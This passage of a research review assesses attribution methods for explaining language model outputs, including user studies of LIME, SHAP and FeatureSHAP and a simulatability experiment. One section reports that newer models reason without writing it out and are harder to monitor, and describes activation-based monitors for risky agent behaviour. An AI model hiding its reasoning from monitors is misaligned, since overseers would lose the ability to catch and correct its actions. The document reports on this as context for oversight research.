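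C-LIME beat L-SHAP on both questions. SHAP's Partition explainer showed no statistically significant difference from either method. But in automated removal tests on the same model and dataset, L-SHAP and C-LIME were almost equal and the Partition explainer was far behind.

Participants also compared scores based on BERTScore, which needs only the text of the replies, with scores based on the model's log-probabilities. They judged the BERTScore-based scores the better explanation by 57% to 35%, and preferred them by 64% to 31%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take this as a sign that access to the text alone may sometimes be enough.

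But the participants couldn't alter the article and rerun the model, so they could only judge whether the highlights looked right. Highlights would look right if they marked the sentences a person would have used to write the summary, even if DistilBART relied on different ones. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their study measures how faithful the explanations seem rather than how faithful they are.

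A survey of software developers and students has the same weakness. Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, introduce FeatureSHAP, a Shapley method for models that write or summarize code. It scores the separate requirements in a coding request, or blocks of code such as a function's signature. It removes combinations of these parts, gets a new answer each time and compares it with the original. A language model divides the requests into parts. When it divided the same request ten times, about 86% of the results matched on average. A different division changes which parts are scored, and therefore the scores.

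The FeatureSHAP survey had 37 participants from the researchers' academic network, including 18 doctoral students, eight master's students and seven people from industry. Each saw six outputs from GPT-4.1-nano with FeatureSHAP's highlights and rated the highlights for faithfulness and usefulness from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 for both, but the median for faithfulness was 3 on one of the outputs.

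Vitale and colleagues conclude that FeatureSHAP helps practitioners interpret outputs and make better-informed decisions. The survey can't establish this, because it didn't include a comparison without highlights or measure whether participants found more mistakes. Participants' comments suggest that highlights could help or harm. One participant would rewrite the prompt after seeing that the model had put little weight on part of the task. Another worried that they might accept code because it handled the highlighted requirements well, and overlook the other requirements.

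Vitale and colleagues also ran an automated test. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves, and kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed identical. On average, FeatureSHAP gave the inserted sentence between 1% and 5% of the total score, depending on the model and task. TokenSHAP gave it 4% to 10%, and random scoring gave it 16% to 19%. The test favours methods that remove text. Leave-one-out would give the inserted sentence a score of zero, because removing it doesn't change the output in any of the cases kept.

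In a harder version, Vitale and colleagues took the inserted text from another prompt in the same dataset. They also asked GPT-5-mini to estimate the importance of each part. FeatureSHAP gave the irrelevant text a lower average score than GPT-5-mini did in five of eight comparisons, and a higher one in the other three. GPT-5-mini could recognize text that didn't belong without knowing how the other model worked, so doing well on this test is weak evidence that a method measures what influenced the model.

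FeatureSHAP takes less computation than TokenSHAP because it scores fewer parts. For code generation with GPT-4.1-nano, a FeatureSHAP explanation took about 15 seconds and cost $0.002, while a TokenSHAP explanation took 51 seconds and cost $0.015. FeatureSHAP evaluated seven combinations per prompt on average, enough to compute exact Shapley values only if a prompt has at most three parts.

### Predicting what a model will do

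Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The study used two classifiers, one that labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and one that used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

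The participants took two tests. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how the model would respond to an edited input, first without an explanation of its response to the original input and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the examples so that participants couldn't do well by giving the correct label.

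They compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation. Anchor finds words or values that almost guarantee the prediction. Prototype shows a similar known example. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction. Composite combines all four methods. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points and participants' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Change, text | Change, tabular | Rating, text | Rating, tabular |
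|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision Boundary | -1.9 | +5.3 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's improvement on tabular data was statistically significant. On text, LIME received the highest rating but raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Ratings did not clearly predict whether a participant would answer correctly. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between -2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

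One of the film-review sentences shows how word scores can mislead. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME gave five words weights below 0.04 and attributed most of the prediction to a starting value of 0.91. An edited version changed three of those words, and the model rated it as negative. Participants had no reason to expect this from such small weights. After they saw explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

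The 2020 study used small recurrent networks for text, not modern language models. It had few participants, and its 95% confidence interval for LIME on text runs from about -9 to +11 points. It therefore doesn't prove that word scores are useless, but it shows that good ratings are poor evidence of usefulness.

Hase and Bansal didn't test SHAP, but Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use it with tabular data in the same year. They observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Token scores for generated text are probably no easier to read, since users also have to know which output the scores explain and what replaced the words removed from the input.

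For next-token prediction, the best evidence is Yin and Neubig's experiment, in which gradient scores raised ten graduate students' accuracy by less than three points. More recent work often studies explanations that models write themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, included a user study with 28 volunteers. There seems to be no large study of whether SHAP scores help people predict a chat model's replies.

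*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) comes closest, but it used GPT-5-mini as the predictor instead of a person. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini received a passage, a question and one model's answer, and predicted the same model's answer to another question about the passage. It did this with and without an explanation of the first answer, for 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

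| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Highest-scored sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Highest-scored word | -0.3 | -1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution result, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's own explanation, written after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

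The attribution scores came from MExGen. Word scores were almost useless here, but sentence scores helped considerably, which suggests that people explaining generated text should start with sentence scores.

But it is unclear why the sentences helped. GPT-5-mini already had the whole passage, and the second question was chosen at random and often concerned a different fact. Rewording the attribution result also removed most of the benefit, although the important evidence should have stayed the same. Quoting a sentence may have led GPT-5-mini to answer in the passage's own words, which would produce more exact matches without a better understanding of the model.

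Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but some of its benefit also came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers, so most of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

### How often people use attribution for generated text

There seems to be no comprehensive survey of how often practitioners use each interpretability method on generated text. The claim that they rarely use token attribution rests on reviews of research papers, statements by a few organizations and individual examples.

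The largest count is of research papers, in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*. Calderon and Reichart (2024) retrieved more than 14,000 papers and used a language model to select about 2,000 on the interpretability of language-processing systems. The model also classified the methods in each paper, and its output matched human experts' judgments more than 90% of the time.

Outside natural language processing, researchers often chose SHAP and LIME, probably because the software is easy to use. They rarely studied a model's internal components. Nearly half of their papers used explanations in ordinary language, which became much more common after large language models appeared.

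This count contradicts any claim that attribution is rare for language models in general. It doesn't show how common attribution is for generated text, because it includes classifiers. It also covers only research published up to 2024, and developers who edit a prompt to fix a chatbot usually don't publish a paper about it.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe LIME, SHAP and similar methods as widely used for text classification but still limited for generative models, citing a 2022 review by Mosca and colleagues that predates most of today's chatbots. Researchers have since proposed many methods for generated text, including TokenSHAP, ReAGent, ContextCite and HETA, so a shortage of methods can no longer explain low use.

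The leading AI laboratories could use almost any method on their own models, since they have the weights. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team moved towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, a result reported in its system card (the document that describes a model's testing). OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's response is to develop monitors that inspect the model's activations directly.

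Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn to practical goals a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey also writes that investigations of bad behaviour often depend on identifying which factors in the context led to a model's decision. Input attribution is meant to identify these factors. To investigate the unexpected Russian reply, however, Anthropic's researchers relied on a prompt edit and descriptions of the activations. Laboratories therefore need to know which parts of the input matter, but they can often find out without scoring every token.

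*Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) applies mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, to language models in finance. In October, Mannix (2026) reported on a Barclays research system that reads the internal states of AI agents and flags when they are about to do something risky, in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*. A few days later, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed the two Barclays analysts about the method in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*.

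Activations have a clear advantage over attribution scores for monitoring an agent, because a monitor must raise an alarm before the agent acts, while attribution explains an output that already exists. But one bank's research project is weak evidence of what most banks do, and the bank may still use SHAP for its credit models.

University courses still cover attribution. For example, Bau Lab's week 7 course notes explain LIME, gradients and the debate over attention weights. Students may learn these methods because they are historically important or to use them with classifiers, so course coverage is also weak evidence that people use them on generated text.

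Token attribution is probably uncommon in work on generated text, especially at the leading laboratories, but the evidence isn't enough to estimate a percentage or tell whether use is rising or falling.

### Where attribution is still in use

Attribution remains popular for text classification, where there is one output to explain and the SHAP library automates most of the process. It also suits many financial tasks. Calderon and Reichart give the example of models that process credit applications, which must comply with US laws against discrimination. A credit decision can be a single number, and a regulator or applicant may want to know which parts of the application affected it. Chen and Guo also explain a classifier's output in their work on financial sentiment.

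Users can check generated code against separate requirements. If a prompt asks for a case-insensitive search function and that requirement gets a score near zero, the developer has a reason to test it. Vitale and colleagues point out that the model may have ignored the requirement or may have produced the right code without needing it. The developer can run the code to find out which happened.

People also use attribution to check answers against supplied documents. ContextCite and TokenShapley (Xiao et al.) are both designed to find the passages a statement is based on. The user can open the highlighted passage and see whether it supports the answer. Imprecise scores are still useful here because they only have to direct the user to the right passage.

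Some research tools still show token scores for whole replies. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes an interactive heatmap that relates each input token to the generated text. A second language model writes an explanation of the heatmap, using an image of it and a list of its most important values. The explanation may make the heatmap easier to understand, but it can be no more accurate than the scores. The tool also searches the analyzed model's training data for documents similar to the prompt.

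Some newer tools also use parts of attribution methods. Anthropic's Jacobian lens identifies the concepts a model represents in its middle layers, using averages of derivatives that measure how changes in those layers affect later ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that calculates the derivatives with layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique was first used to score inputs, but here it helps researchers read the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, so a survey that counted only input scores would miss this use.

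### Whether the scores teach anything new

People may learn little about a model even from accurate scores. An attribution method explains one output for one input, so its scores give little basis for predicting what the model will do with very different inputs. People might learn the same things, or more, by running the model on many test inputs and looking for patterns.

The vodka example from SHAP's documentation illustrates this objection. The scores showed that "Russian" made "vodka" more likely, but the evidence of a stereotype came from comparing "Russian" with other nationalities. A researcher could make that comparison without attribution scores by changing the nationality and measuring the probability of "vodka" each time.

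Hase and Bansal's forward test provides some evidence on this point, because participants studied examples without explanations before they saw the same examples with them. For LIME on text, the combined forward and counterfactual results showed almost no benefit from adding explanations. A more direct experiment would compare people given attribution scores with people given the same amount of time to try their own prompts.

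The objection does not apply to a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues, in which people looked for inputs that would fool a text classifier. Token scores showed which words mattered most to the classifier's decision, and people could find new mistakes more easily by changing those words. The scores were useful because people could use them to choose which edit to try next, then run the classifier again to see whether it had worked.

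The method still took a lot of human effort and could only find mistakes close to an existing example, and Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to scale. A language model could now suggest and test many of the edits, which might remove much of that work. For generated text, the search would also need a reliable way to decide whether each new reply was a mistake, which is much easier when the output is a classifier's label.
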